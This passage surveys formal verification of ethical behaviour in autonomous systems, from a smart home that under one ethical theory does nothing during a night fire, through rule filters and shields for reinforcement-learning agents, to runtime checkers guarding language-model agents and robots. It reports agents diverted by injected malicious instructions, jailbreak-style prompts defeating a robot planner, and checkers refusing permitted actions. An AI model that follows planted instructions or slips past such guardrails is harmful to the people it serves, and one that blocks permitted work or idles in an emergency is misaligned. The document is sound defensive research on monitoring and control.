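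The elicitation method continues until everyone's concerns are resolved, but it does not specify what happens if they cannot be. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* records one small disagreement among experts. One thought that refusing to share data without consent was simply a legal requirement, while two others thought that it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers agreed with the first. The robot's behaviour did not depend on the answer, but the researchers would have followed the same procedure if it had, adopting a suggestion once they all agreed on it. Even if patients had also approved the rules, that would not have proved the rules correct.

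Another approach is to leave the hard cases to a person at the time. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype for assessing patients who arrive at an emergency department. Clinicians specified its rules, and hospital staff and patients helped develop it. It suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments, and a clinician makes the final judgement. This works in a hospital, where a clinician is present anyway. A home robot often has only the resident to ask, and on questions such as whether to shut the door, the resident's answer should usually be enough. Medicine reminders are harder, because a resident who tells the robot to stop them may be exercising their autonomy or may be confused, and their doctor and family may disagree about which. The SLEEC@run.time researchers suggest that a future version could let the patient negotiate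 with the robot over a response, but someone would still have to decide beforehand which responses are negotiable.

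## The smart home that would not evacuate

The rehabilitation robot's rules tell it what to do in each situation. Designers can instead give a machine a theory from moral philosophy and let it work out which actions are acceptable. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that evaluates the same action under several such theories. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, a rebuilt version of HERA as an agent that AJPF can check. One Juno agent ran a smart home, and under one of the theories it would not evacuate people during a fire at night.

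### Judging an action by what causes what

For each decision, a person writes a small causal model that lists the available actions and their possible consequences, with an equation for what brings each consequence about. The model also gives each consequence a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and records what each action is intended to achieve. An ethical theory becomes a formula, and HERA checks whether the formula is true of the model. Lindner and his co-authors call this model checking, but it covers a single decision, not every execution over time.

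HERA counts x as a cause of y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To test this, it sets x to false, leaves everything else alone and recalculates.

The utilitarian theory permits only the action with the highest total utility. A Kantian theory, which HERA takes from *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), permits an action only if everyone it uses as a means also benefits from one of its goals. The third theory, the principle of double effect, comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad effects. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016) put it into logic to solve a dilemma from Winfield's robot experiments. In HERA, an action has to meet five conditions:

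1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
4. No bad consequence is a cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of its consequences add up to more than zero.

Suppose a care robot falsely tells Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief (−1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). The utilitarian theory permits the lie because the total value is higher than if the robot says nothing. Double effect forbids it under condition 4 because the robot uses the false belief to make him healthy.

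The theories also disagree about trivial matters. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a house just before Christmas with a restless child and a mother who has not wrapped the presents. A video game would keep the child quiet but is bad for the child. The utilitarian house turns the game on, and the mother watches television. The Kantian house turns it on and reminds her about the presents, so that the child benefits too, while the double-effect house does nothing.

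### Fire in the dark

Dennis and Fisher published the fire example in 2024. In slightly shortened notation, where := means "is true exactly when", the causal model is:

lightsOn := turnOnLights

canSee := lightsOn ∨ daylight

leave := evacuate ∧ canSee

danger := fire

safe := leave ∨ ¬danger

The lights being on has utility −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has utility +10. Nothing else has a listed utility, so the table counts everything else as 0. There is a fire, it is dark, and the house has two actions to choose from or combine:

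| The house | Result | Total | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does neither | Nobody gets out | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Turns on the lights | People can see, but nobody starts an evacuation | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Starts an evacuation | People cannot see the way out | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Does both | Everyone gets out | +9 | 2, 3, 4 |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the result in the last row to condition 4. Without the lights, people could not see to leave, and so would not be safe. The lights are therefore a cause of people's safety, and because they have utility −1, they are a bad means to a good end. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing, so the house does not evacuate anyone from the fire.

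The last row also breaks conditions 2 and 3, though Dennis and Fisher do not mention this. Their model lists "lights on" (−1) as an intended consequence, and the only other one, people leaving, has no utility of its own. These look like slips in a simplified listing, since condition 3 would stop the house from evacuating people even in daylight. Naming people's safety as the intended consequence would fix both, and condition 4 would still forbid the evacuation at night.

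The fault also appears without a fire. In a version of the example from Dennis's talks, being able to see is worth 2 in some contexts. In those contexts, turning on a lamp for somebody to read by has a total value of +1, but condition 4 forbids it for the same reason, so a resident would notice the fault on the first evening.

### Moving the −1

The Juno researchers could not agree on a solution in 2021. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on:

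electricityUsed := lightsOn

The −1 moves from lightsOn to electricityUsed. The total is still +9, but the bad consequence no longer causes anything in the model, so it is only a side effect. If the house also intends people's safety, all five conditions hold and it can evacuate them.

There is a good argument for putting the −1 on electricity, because nobody objects to the light itself and a lamp running on free power would light the way out just as well. The 2021 study already did this in one example, which suggests that it is a natural way to describe a lamp.

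But a lamp shines because it uses electricity. If the model reflected this, the light would depend on the electricity, and condition 4 would forbid the evacuation again. The designers could reply that the harm lies in the emissions or the bill, which do come afterwards. However, if a designer similarly moved the −1 from Mr Smith's false belief to the loss of trust that follows, double effect would permit the robot's lie. A designer who dislikes a verdict can usually find some later event to assign the harm to.

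Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the problem of closeness. It is hard to say when a harm is a side effect of the means and when it is so close to the means that it is part of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, no clear solution has emerged.

The repair is principled only if the designers can say where the harm lies without first looking at the verdict. They might ask whether something would still be bad if it had no consequences. A lit lamp would not be, but many people would say that deceiving Mr Smith is wrong even if he never finds out. By that test, the −1 can move in the fire example but must stay where it is in the lie example. The software cannot apply the test, and people will disagree about some of the answers.

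Another repair would apply condition 4 only to harms above some threshold. This would stay closer to the doctrine, which traditionally concerns grave harms such as killing. According to the encyclopedia, causing harm as a means is not always wrong, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. A threshold would exempt the lamp, but with HERA's present numbers it would also exempt the lie, because a false belief has utility −1 too. This repair would therefore also require reconsidering the numbers.

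HERA's conditions also leave out part of a traditional formulation, which requires avoiding the bad effect if the good one can be achieved without it. In a daytime fire, the repaired house could turn on every light while evacuating. All five conditions would hold with a total of +9, although evacuating without the lights would score +10.

### Two kinds of property

Juno did not misapply its theory. Dennis and colleagues had shown that any action it carries out, apart from doing nothing, is one the reasoner judged permissible. The house that ignores the fire satisfies this property because doing nothing is exempt.

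Dennis and Fisher therefore separate two kinds of property. One concerns the reasoning mechanism, and usually requires that the machine always picks the least unethical option according to its theory. Their example is the robot governed by Asimov's laws. The other concerns stated scenarios, in which people have already decided what the right answer is. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always chooses to evacuate if there is a fire, whether it is day or night and whatever else is going on. In the notation of the 2021 study, this is

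□(B fire ⇒ ◇ D evacuate)

where D means that the agent has attempted the action. The double-effect house violates this formula when a fire starts in the dark.

They compare the two kinds to verification and validation, and cite the uncrewed aircraft's low-fuel check as another scenario property. In her talks, Dennis also listed "sanity checks", such as overriding safety concerns and legal constraints, separately from probing specific scenarios.

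Scenario properties only work where people agree on the answer, and somebody has to write them carefully. The fire formula requires an attempt to evacuate, so a house that sounded the alarm and left the lights off would satisfy it, although nobody could find the way out. A stricter version would require the house to attempt the evacuation while it believes that people can see:

□(B fire ⇒ ◇(D evacuate ∧ B canSee))

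### Why sign-off was not enough

Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to some researchers' argument that theories written out explicitly need no such checks. These researchers argue that the people affected can read and approve the rules and utilities, which makes the system "correct by construction".

Each part of the model looks reasonable by itself. Lights use electricity, people need light to see, safety matters far more than the bill, and double effect is a respected principle. The fault appears only when someone follows the −1 through three equations and then applies condition 4. The developers missed it because they had not fully understood the conditions of their own theory. Dennis and Fisher doubt that translating the equations into plain language would have helped people without training in this kind of reasoning.

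This is one example, and it shows developers missing the error rather than stakeholders, since nobody reports asking residents to approve the model. It is still convincing, because residents would hardly do better than the people who wrote the theory into software. It counts against asking residents to approve numbers and equations. If the developers had shown residents a list of situations and what the house would do in each, residents would have noticed "fire, at night: do nothing" at once. Sign-off and scenario checking therefore work well together, with residents judging the answers and the checker making sure that they hold in every background.

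### When the context or the theory changes

A smart home's priorities also have to change with the situation. In Juno, each context has a condition, such as "night" or "fire", and a set of changes to a default model. At night, for example, being able to see loses its value and waking people has a negative utility. Juno applies the changes from every context that holds, so the researchers require that contexts which can overlap never give the same consequence different utilities.

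By default, leaving the house has a slightly negative value, −1, because people would rather stay at home. In the 2021 case study, the fire context sets this value to 0. If it stayed at −1 during a fire, leaving would be a bad means to safety, and double effect would forbid evacuation in daylight. Dennis's talks list the −1 without the fire context.

AJPF tried every combination and sequence of contexts and proved the evacuation formula, with D evacuate, for both a utilitarian and a Kantian house. The Kantian theory only rules actions out. On a quiet evening it does not rank turning on the lights against evacuating the house, so the researchers used the utilitarian theory to choose among the permitted actions. The Kantian house evacuates because the utilitarian theory recommends it and the Kantian theory permits it.

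Dennis and colleagues report no such proof for double effect. A result for one ethical theory does not carry over to another, even when the house, utilities and contexts stay the same, so designers who change the theory have to run the check again.

The same applies when residents change the settings, for instance because they now worry less about screen time. The 2021 study suggests that a counterexample would show them which situation the house no longer handles correctly. Koay and colleagues judged counterexamples too complex for residents, but a message such as "with these settings, the house will not evacuate at night" is easier to understand than a list of states. Dennis and Fisher imagine houses that learn their residents' values and keep rechecking themselves against standard scenarios.

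Juno's contexts can change utilities, goals and background facts, but not the causal equations. If the fire cuts off the electricity, the model still predicts that the lights will come on. HERA has the same limit. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that HERA's agents cannot revise their causal models when they get new information, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to build the models by hand. They have added a way for a robot to learn what people value from their praise and criticism, but not yet a way to learn causal relationships.

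### Deducing moral properties

Bonnet, Mermet and Simon use deduction instead of model checking in *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* (multi-agent systems). Moral rules often conflict, and people then follow an ethical rule to decide which one to favour. The three researchers derive a set of formal properties from an ethical rule that orders the moral rules according to a system of values. If they can prove that an agent's behaviour satisfies these properties, the agent follows the ethical rule.

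*Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (Mermet) describes an earlier form of the method. The proofs draw on a framework for formally specifying agents and proving properties of them, which *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents Systems* (Mermet and Simon, 2015) presents.

An ethical rule for the smart home might put "get people out of a fire" above "save electricity". This would yield roughly two properties: the house evacuates people whenever there is a fire, and it turns on the lights only if somebody needs them. Deduction could prove both for any number of residents and any electricity price without listing the cases. However, a proof may fail because the property is false or only because the prover needs help, whereas a model checker can produce a counterexample.

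This ranking would have avoided the fault because it puts safety above saving electricity. But the properties are derived from the ethical rule, so checking them shows only whether the agent follows the rule, not whether the rule is good. If the designers had chosen double effect, the properties would have restated its five conditions, and the house that does nothing could have satisfied them.

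## Learned policies under formal norms

The smart home and the machines before it followed rules, plans or models that people had written and could read. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy, a function that picks an action in every state, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. A policy contains no rule like "if a person is ahead, stop". One simple kind scores each move by adding up weighted features of the situation, such as the distance to an obstacle, and takes the move with the highest score. Others are neural networks with thousands or millions of weights. Nobody can tell by reading the weights whether such a policy keeps a rule.

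Trying every situation is usually infeasible too. In one version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the maze holds 97 food pellets, each either eaten or not, which gives more than 10²⁹ combinations even without counting the characters' positions. A BDI agent avoids this problem because it has only a few dozen yes-or-no beliefs.

Designers can build a penalty for breaking rules into the reward, but Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues object in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) that this gives limited guarantees. It also means retraining the agent from scratch whenever the rules change. Neufeld and colleagues instead kept the policy unchanged and filtered its actions.

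### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost is fatal, unless Pac-Man has eaten a "power pellet", which makes the ghosts scared and edible. Eating a scared ghost earns 200 points, a food pellet 10, and clearing the maze 500. The researchers imposed a norm from earlier work:

F eat(pacman, ghost)

F means "forbidden". The agent can only move in four directions or stay put, so the supervisor also needs norms about what counts as eating. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and could end up in the cell to the north. Software generates these norms again at every step, and a theorem prover then takes about a millisecond on average to work out which moves are forbidden. The policy picks its best move from the rest. Like this supervisor, the rule engine on the rehabilitation centre's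 care robot runs alongside software that it does not change.

Sometimes every move breaks a norm, typically when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. The supervisor then treats each move in turn as obligatory and scores it by the number of norms that apply minus the number that are defeated. It returns the moves with the highest score, and the policy breaks any tie. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, who held that when sacred commands conflict, people should prefer the one that conflicts with the fewest others. The score ignores how serious each norm is, so the supervisor can prefer breaking one grave norm to breaking two trivial ones, whereas an Ethan agent would break the two trivial ones.

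The logic can also express duties that apply only when another duty is broken, like the one in Chisholm's story of the surgeon. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. In a trapped position from their logs, moving broke two norms under the new rule and staying put broke one, so the supervisor allowed only staying put.

They tested each set of norms over 1,000 games, using an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

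| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts, keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, keep out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The basic norm cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly changed the number of wins. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had reported an earlier test of 100 games in which the agent ate none. The later test was longer and used a retrained agent.

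The researchers then proved that Pac-Man lacks a permitted move only when it is trapped between two ghosts or in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. But this proof is about the norm, and Pac-Man can eat a ghost without breaking it. If Pac-Man and a normal ghost enter a power pellet's cell together, the game first makes the ghost scared and then lets Pac-Man eat it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) encodes the same norms in a different logic and has the same gap.

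In the last two rows, the agent obeys the norms perfectly but is nearly useless. Avoiding the areas around the power pellets makes winning impossible, because those areas also contain food. Avoiding only the pellets themselves should still allow a win, but the policy was trained without the supervisor and keeps ranking the blocked move first. Its second choice is sometimes to stay put, so Pac-Man may stand next to the pellet until a ghost arrives.

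Later work therefore brought the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor while an agent learns a smaller game with one ghost, under a duty to be benevolent. Eating the blue ghost violates this duty because the ghost counts as a person. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added a technique that counts violations. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violating norms, including those with exceptions or time limits. Such training could teach Pac-Man to stay out of risky corridors, but it brings back the problem with penalties, so a guarantee still requires the filter.

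### Shields

The supervisor looks one move ahead, so it lets Pac-Man enter a corridor that is about to close. A shield takes every later move into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) starts from a safety rule, written as an automaton that enters an error state when the rule is broken, and a simplified model of the environment. Together these define a game in which the agent acts and the environment responds. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the environment does. Software can find the safe states by elimination:

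1. Remove the error states.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The shield is built by removing unsafe states, and it permits an action only if every possible result is a state that remains. In a dead end, the innermost cell is removed first, then the cell before it, and so on, until the shield blocks the entrance whenever a scared ghost is close enough to follow. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and then replace any unsafe choice.

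This guarantee covers the whole future, provided that the model includes everything the environment can do. A shield is less flexible, however. Neufeld and colleagues point out that it is computed before the agent starts work, whereas their supervisor can accept new norms during operation. They add that the temporal logic behind shields cannot express duties that depend on a violation. A strict shield also gives no guidance once no safe action is left, while the supervisor then searches for the least bad action. If ghosts in the model can be as hostile as possible, a shield against eating them might forbid the power pellets altogether, with the results in the table.

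By 2026 shields had become much easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates a PRISM model of a grid-world game from a single command and computes the shield once, before training. In one game, the agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava, and the shield is based on

Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]

which asks for the lowest probability, over all strategies, of ever ending up in the lava. The designer sets a threshold for the risk. In another game an adversary chases the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as it can.

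The shield works without access to the learner's internals, so this approach suits neural networks. Its weak point is the model of the environment. Users do not have to write or read this model, which is reasonable when the environment is a computer game whose rules software can copy. For a hospital ward, somebody has to write the model by hand, and other people should read it.

### Repairing a drone's route

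Another approach is to check the policy itself. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applied this approach to automated vehicles, using a deontic logic to express what an agent ought to bring about. Earlier researchers had written the RSS driving rules in temporal logic to monitor journeys, but had not addressed obligation or uncertainty.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the approach to learned policies. In their main example, a drone carries a heart for transplant across a windy city, drawn as a grid. Each move goes the intended way 70% of the time. The hospital is worth 10 points and every other square costs 1, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route, past a children's playground. The designers want the drone to meet an obligation:

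O(P≥0.75 [□¬playground])

The drone ought to make sure that, with a probability of at least 0.75, it never flies over the playground. The O is close to the operator from John Horty's logic that Arkoudas and Bringsjord used in 2005. The check has three steps:

1. Calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not take, which leaves a model governed only by chance.
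3. Have Storm, a model checker for probabilities, test whether the formula inside the O holds.

In this logic, an agent ought to do whatever all its highest-reward strategies guarantee. If the reward leads the drone to fly over the playground, the check returns "false", which strictly means that the drone has no duty to avoid the playground. Most people would say that it has the duty and is about to break it. The designers can conclude from this result that their reward conflicts with their norm.

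The repair changes the policy and leaves the reward as it was. For each of 64 probabilities (four actions in each of 16 squares), the software calculates how a small change would affect the chance of avoiding the playground, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Once the chance reaches 0.75, the software adjusts the policy towards more reward until the chance drops below 0.75 again, and so on. The researchers compared this with averaging the two goals at every step:

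| Policy | Expected reward | Chance of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 142 | Near 0 |
| Averaging | Just under 110 | Near 1 |
| Alternating | Almost 120 | About 0.75 |

The alternating method earns more because it uses up all the risk the obligation allows, which here means flying over the playground about one flight in four. The best possible probability of avoiding the playground is 0.998. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis, and their results support this, since the drone takes about as much risk as the threshold permits. The probability of avoiding the playground also fluctuates around the threshold, so designers have to check the final policy again.

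They also tested removing a shield in 24 randomly generated grids, where an agent had learned to earn rewards while the shield kept it off forbidden squares. Without the shield, its average chance of following the rule fell below 0.2, because it had never learned to avoid those squares. Good behaviour under a shield is therefore no evidence that the policy would follow the rule without one. When they also trained the policy to follow the rule, they concluded that the shield could be removed, although the average chance levelled out somewhat below the required 0.75.

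Their largest check used a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, and took about 20 to 25 seconds per obligation. The model was a table built from recorded runs of a random controller, so the result applies to the real cart only as far as the table matches its behavior.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) aimed for a stronger guarantee, that the policy meets its obligation at every stage of improvement. Their algorithm starts from a policy that meets the obligation and changes one state's action at a time. In its basic form, it accepts a change only if the reward rises and the new action passes a test. They prove that the algorithm provides this guarantee and ends at a policy that no single permitted change can improve.

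The published test is too weak for this because it checks whether the chance of success from the current state, rather than from the start, meets the threshold. Suppose a drone must reach a hospital with a probability of at least 0.5. On the first leg, it reaches a relay station half the time and is lost otherwise. From the station, a slow route always reaches the hospital, and a fast route with a higher reward reaches it half the time. Taking the slow route gives exactly the required 0.5 chance from the start. The algorithm also accepts the fast route, because its chance from the station is 0.5, but this lowers the chance from the start to 0.25. Recalculating the chance from the start after every change would fix this but take more computing time.

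The 2025 work is more ambitious than the 2024 work but was tested on a much smaller scale, with one model of four states and another of six. Random exploration helped the algorithm find better policies, but for the harder of the two kinds of obligation, the algorithm found the best policy on the six-state model in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Fairness rules for classifiers

Many learned systems never move through a world at all and only sort people into categories. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, wrote norms for two of them: COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan approvals. One kind of norm forbids a system to use sensitive features in its predictions. For gender, it might read

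□O ¬usesGender

At all times, the system ought not to use gender.

The researchers proved theorems about how obligations, permissions and prohibitions follow from their axioms. These theorems hold for any system that fits the axioms and are not specific to COMPAS. For the two real systems, the researchers derived properties from the data and the systems' predictions, then checked them with an automated theorem prover. Both systems failed some important properties on fairness and non-discrimination and satisfied others. The prover's reasoning is exact, but its results for these systems depend on measurements.

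When a norm is checked against recorded decisions, a finding that the system violates it is usually more reliable than a finding that the system satisfies it. If two loan applicants differ only in gender and get different answers, the system has broken a norm of equal treatment, and no further data can change that. A thousand pairs with matching answers don't prove that the system satisfies the norm, because □ ("always") also covers future applicants. For norms about groups, such as equal error rates for men and women, both findings are less certain, because a difference in the sample may be due to chance.

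Priya and Rao expect their framework to extend to reinforcement learning and language models, though agents that plan in natural language are harder to formalize in logic. *Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

### Proofs about the network itself

A classifier that passes a check of its past decisions could be proved compliant if software analysed the classifier itself. Many neural networks consist of units that either output zero or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can handle exactly. But a thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so verifiers have to rule out many patterns at once or settle for rough bounds on the output.

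A loan classifier is a better candidate for such a proof than a driverless car's perception system. "Changing the applicant's gender, and nothing else, never changes the decision" is a precise statement about the classifier's inputs and outputs, and for a small network a verifier could in principle determine whether it holds for every possible applicant. But the network might still use part-time work or a gap in employment as a proxy for gender, so women could get fewer loans than men with the same ability to repay even though the proof is correct.

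## Language-model agents under formal rules

Developers build language-model agents by connecting a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to tools that send emails, move money or steer a robot, and letting the model choose which tool to use next. The model accepts any text, so it is harder to write down what to prove about it than about a loan classifier, which has a fixed list of inputs. Nobody can currently prove that the model will follow a rule, and *Formal Raising* describes verifying the internals of arbitrary language models as unrealistic with current techniques.

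Researchers therefore usually verify a much smaller component, a checker between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action, the checker compares it with a rule, and only permitted actions go ahead. The supervisor that filtered Pac-Man's moves worked the same way. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early application of the idea to robots. People stated the constraints in ordinary language, and software enforced them in temporal logic.

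### Checking each action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The rule is, in paraphrase:

- when the agent is about to transfer money,
- and the recipient is not a family member,
- ask the user to confirm.

They do not use temporal logic, but the rule has roughly the effect of

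□((transfer ∧ ¬toFamily) ⇒ confirmed)

The response can also be to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and have it plan again. Wang and colleagues enforce the rule with ordinary code that tests it every time the agent is about to act, and they prove nothing in advance.

Researchers wrote 12 rules for a household robot and tested them on 250 hazardous tasks. One rule, which covered 96 of the tasks, stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If somebody tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop, the robot fills the mug and takes it to the laptop before the rule checker stops it. The rule also blocks some harmless requests, such as filling a vase that nobody added to the list.

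Wang and colleagues also report that their rules caught over 90% of the risky programs written by a coding agent. Their counts by category add up to 333 of 422, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded. Inspection showed that the agent had not written the requested flaw in those two categories.

### Proving the checker correct

A checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a project at Google, prove the checker's code correct before using it. Their method has five steps:

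1. A person states a rule in plain language, such as which patient databases each kind of hospital employee may consult.
2. A language model writes a short Python function that answers "allow" or "deny", and a list of logical statements that the function must satisfy.
3. The model lists ambiguities in the rule and the person resolves them. If nobody is available, the software picks the most plausible reading.
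4. Software tests the function, and the model corrects it until it passes.
5. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the statements. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

The statements take the form {pre} program {post}. If "pre" is true when the program starts, "post" is true when it finishes. For the hospital, this might be

{known(role)} policy {allow ⇒ database ∈ permitted(role)}

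For a role that the hospital recognises, the function allows access only to databases that the role may consult. The proof covers every combination of role and database, including untested ones. But a function that always denies access would also satisfy this property, so the list also needs the converse, database ∈ permitted(role) ⇒ allow. Miculicich and colleagues instruct the model to write statements about both allowed and denied cases.

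Before the agent acts, a language model reads the planned action and fills in the role and the database. The proved function then allows or refuses the action. On a benchmark of hospital access rules, the system was right every time. On a benchmark of website tasks, it was right in 95% to 97% of cases, and most of its mistakes were refusals of permitted actions.

A third benchmark exposed agents to malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time against undefended agents, depending on the underlying model, and never against agents with VeriGuard. A much simpler defence, asking a language model directly whether each action broke the rules, also stopped every attack. However, agents with VeriGuard completed more of their legitimate tasks, for example 63% against 40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, successful attacks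 fell to zero before they added the proof, so the benefit of the proof lies in cases that the benchmark left out.

### Checking a robot's plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, check whole plans, using temporal logic. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with plain rules: respect people's privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas. The robot keeps a map of the regions, objects and people it has found. A separate language model, which never sees the user's instructions, reads the rules and the map and writes formulas such as

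□¬inspect(person1)

□¬goto(sidewalk2)

The first formula, which comes from the privacy rule, requires that the robot never examine a particular person. The second requires it to stay away from a stretch of pavement where somebody is standing.

Software joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. It then runs the robot's planned actions through the automaton one by one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan obeys the formulas and goes ahead. Otherwise the software rejects the plan and falls back on the formulas, which the robot can satisfy by staying where it is. When the robot finds another person, the language model writes new formulas.

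Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard lets through obeys the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They add that safety therefore depends on whether the formulas match what the designer means by safe.

The table gives the main results for the three systems. The tests differ too much for a comparison between rows.

| System and test | Unsafe outcomes without and with the checker | Tasks completed without and with it | Cost of a check |
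|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79%, depending on the hazard; 0% | 59%; 54% (safe tasks) | About 1 millisecond, plus any wait for the user |
| VeriGuard, software agents under attack (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 52%; 0% | 42%; 63% | A model call to fill in the facts |
| RoboGuard, simulated mobile robot | 92%; 2% | 100%; 100% (safe tasks) | One model call, about 4,300 tokens (short pieces of text) |

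Task completion rose with VeriGuard because the attacks had diverted the undefended agents from their work. The 92% figure for the mobile robot comes from instructions written to defeat the planner's safety training. Without RoboGuard, only 1.3% of direct harmful requests succeeded, because the planner refused almost all of them.

### The bedroom door

None of the three systems comes with a rule about bedrooms, but their methods can be combined to make one. Suppose a resident tells her household robot not to enter the bedroom without permission. A first attempt might be

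¬enterBedroom W permission

The robot does not enter the bedroom unless it has received permission. This formula fails after the first visit, because one "yes" on Monday satisfies it for good, and the robot may then come in every night. A better version is

□(enterBedroom ⇒ permitted)

Here the checker stores "permitted" as a fact. It becomes true when the resident gives permission, and false when the robot leaves the room or she withdraws it. The proposition enterBedroom must be true whenever the robot's route passes through the bedroom, even if the robot is going to another room, such as the bathroom.

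One evening, the resident is in the living room and asks the robot to fetch her glasses. The model proposes a plan, and the checker goes through it:

| Event | "Permitted" at that moment | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is about to go to the hall | False | Allow |
| Robot is about to enter the bedroom | False | Hold the action and ask the resident |
| Resident says yes | Becomes true | |
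| Robot is about to enter the bedroom | True | Allow |
| Robot is about to pick up the glasses | True | Allow |
| Robot returns to the living room | Becomes false | Allow |
| Robot is about to enter the bedroom for her book | False | Hold the action and ask the resident |

This checker is even smaller than the linen robot example from the first section, and a person can verify it by hand. It lets the robot enter only when "permitted" is true, and only an event recorded as permission makes "permitted" true. The rule therefore holds for every sequence of actions that any language model could propose, so the proof still applies if the manufacturer replaces the model.

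### The step that no proof covers

Most people would say that the resident gave permission when she asked for her glasses. The checker asked anyway, because nothing had turned her request into the proposition "permitted". From the resident's words to the robot's movement there are four steps:

1. The resident says something, such as "go on then, but knock first".
2. **A language model decides whether "permitted" is true. No proof covers this step.**
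3. The checker applies the rule.
4. The robot enters or waits.

Proving step 2 correct would require a mathematical definition of giving permission, which nobody has. The same words may give permission or not, depending on who says them, whether that person is talking to the robot, and whether they are joking. Researchers can test the model on a thousand sentences and measure how often it errs, but this would not prove that step 2 is correct.

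Image recognition raises the same problem. The robot's map labels a room "bedroom" because software recognised a bed there, but in a studio flat the bed is in the living room. As with the Cruise car that misclassified its collision, the checker can then apply its rule correctly to false information.

Every system described here has a step like this. In VeriGuard, a language model fills in the employee's role. In AgentSpec, somebody has to write the test for "family member". If the test only looks for the name Bob on a list of relatives, it will mistake a new colleague called Bob for the son. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map.

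Software that translates sentences into temporal logic often produces well-formed formulas without defining the propositions in them. *GinSign* (2025) links each phrase to an item on the system's own list, so that "the bedroom" might become region 4. This keeps formulas from referring to things that are not on the list, but it does not show that region 4 is the bedroom.

Designers can also make permission easier to recognize by putting an "allow once" button on the resident's phone, which would give the software a signal it does not have to interpret. Someone else could still press the button, but that is an ordinary security problem. The resident would, however, have to find her phone, which may be hard without her glasses.

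### When every option breaks a rule

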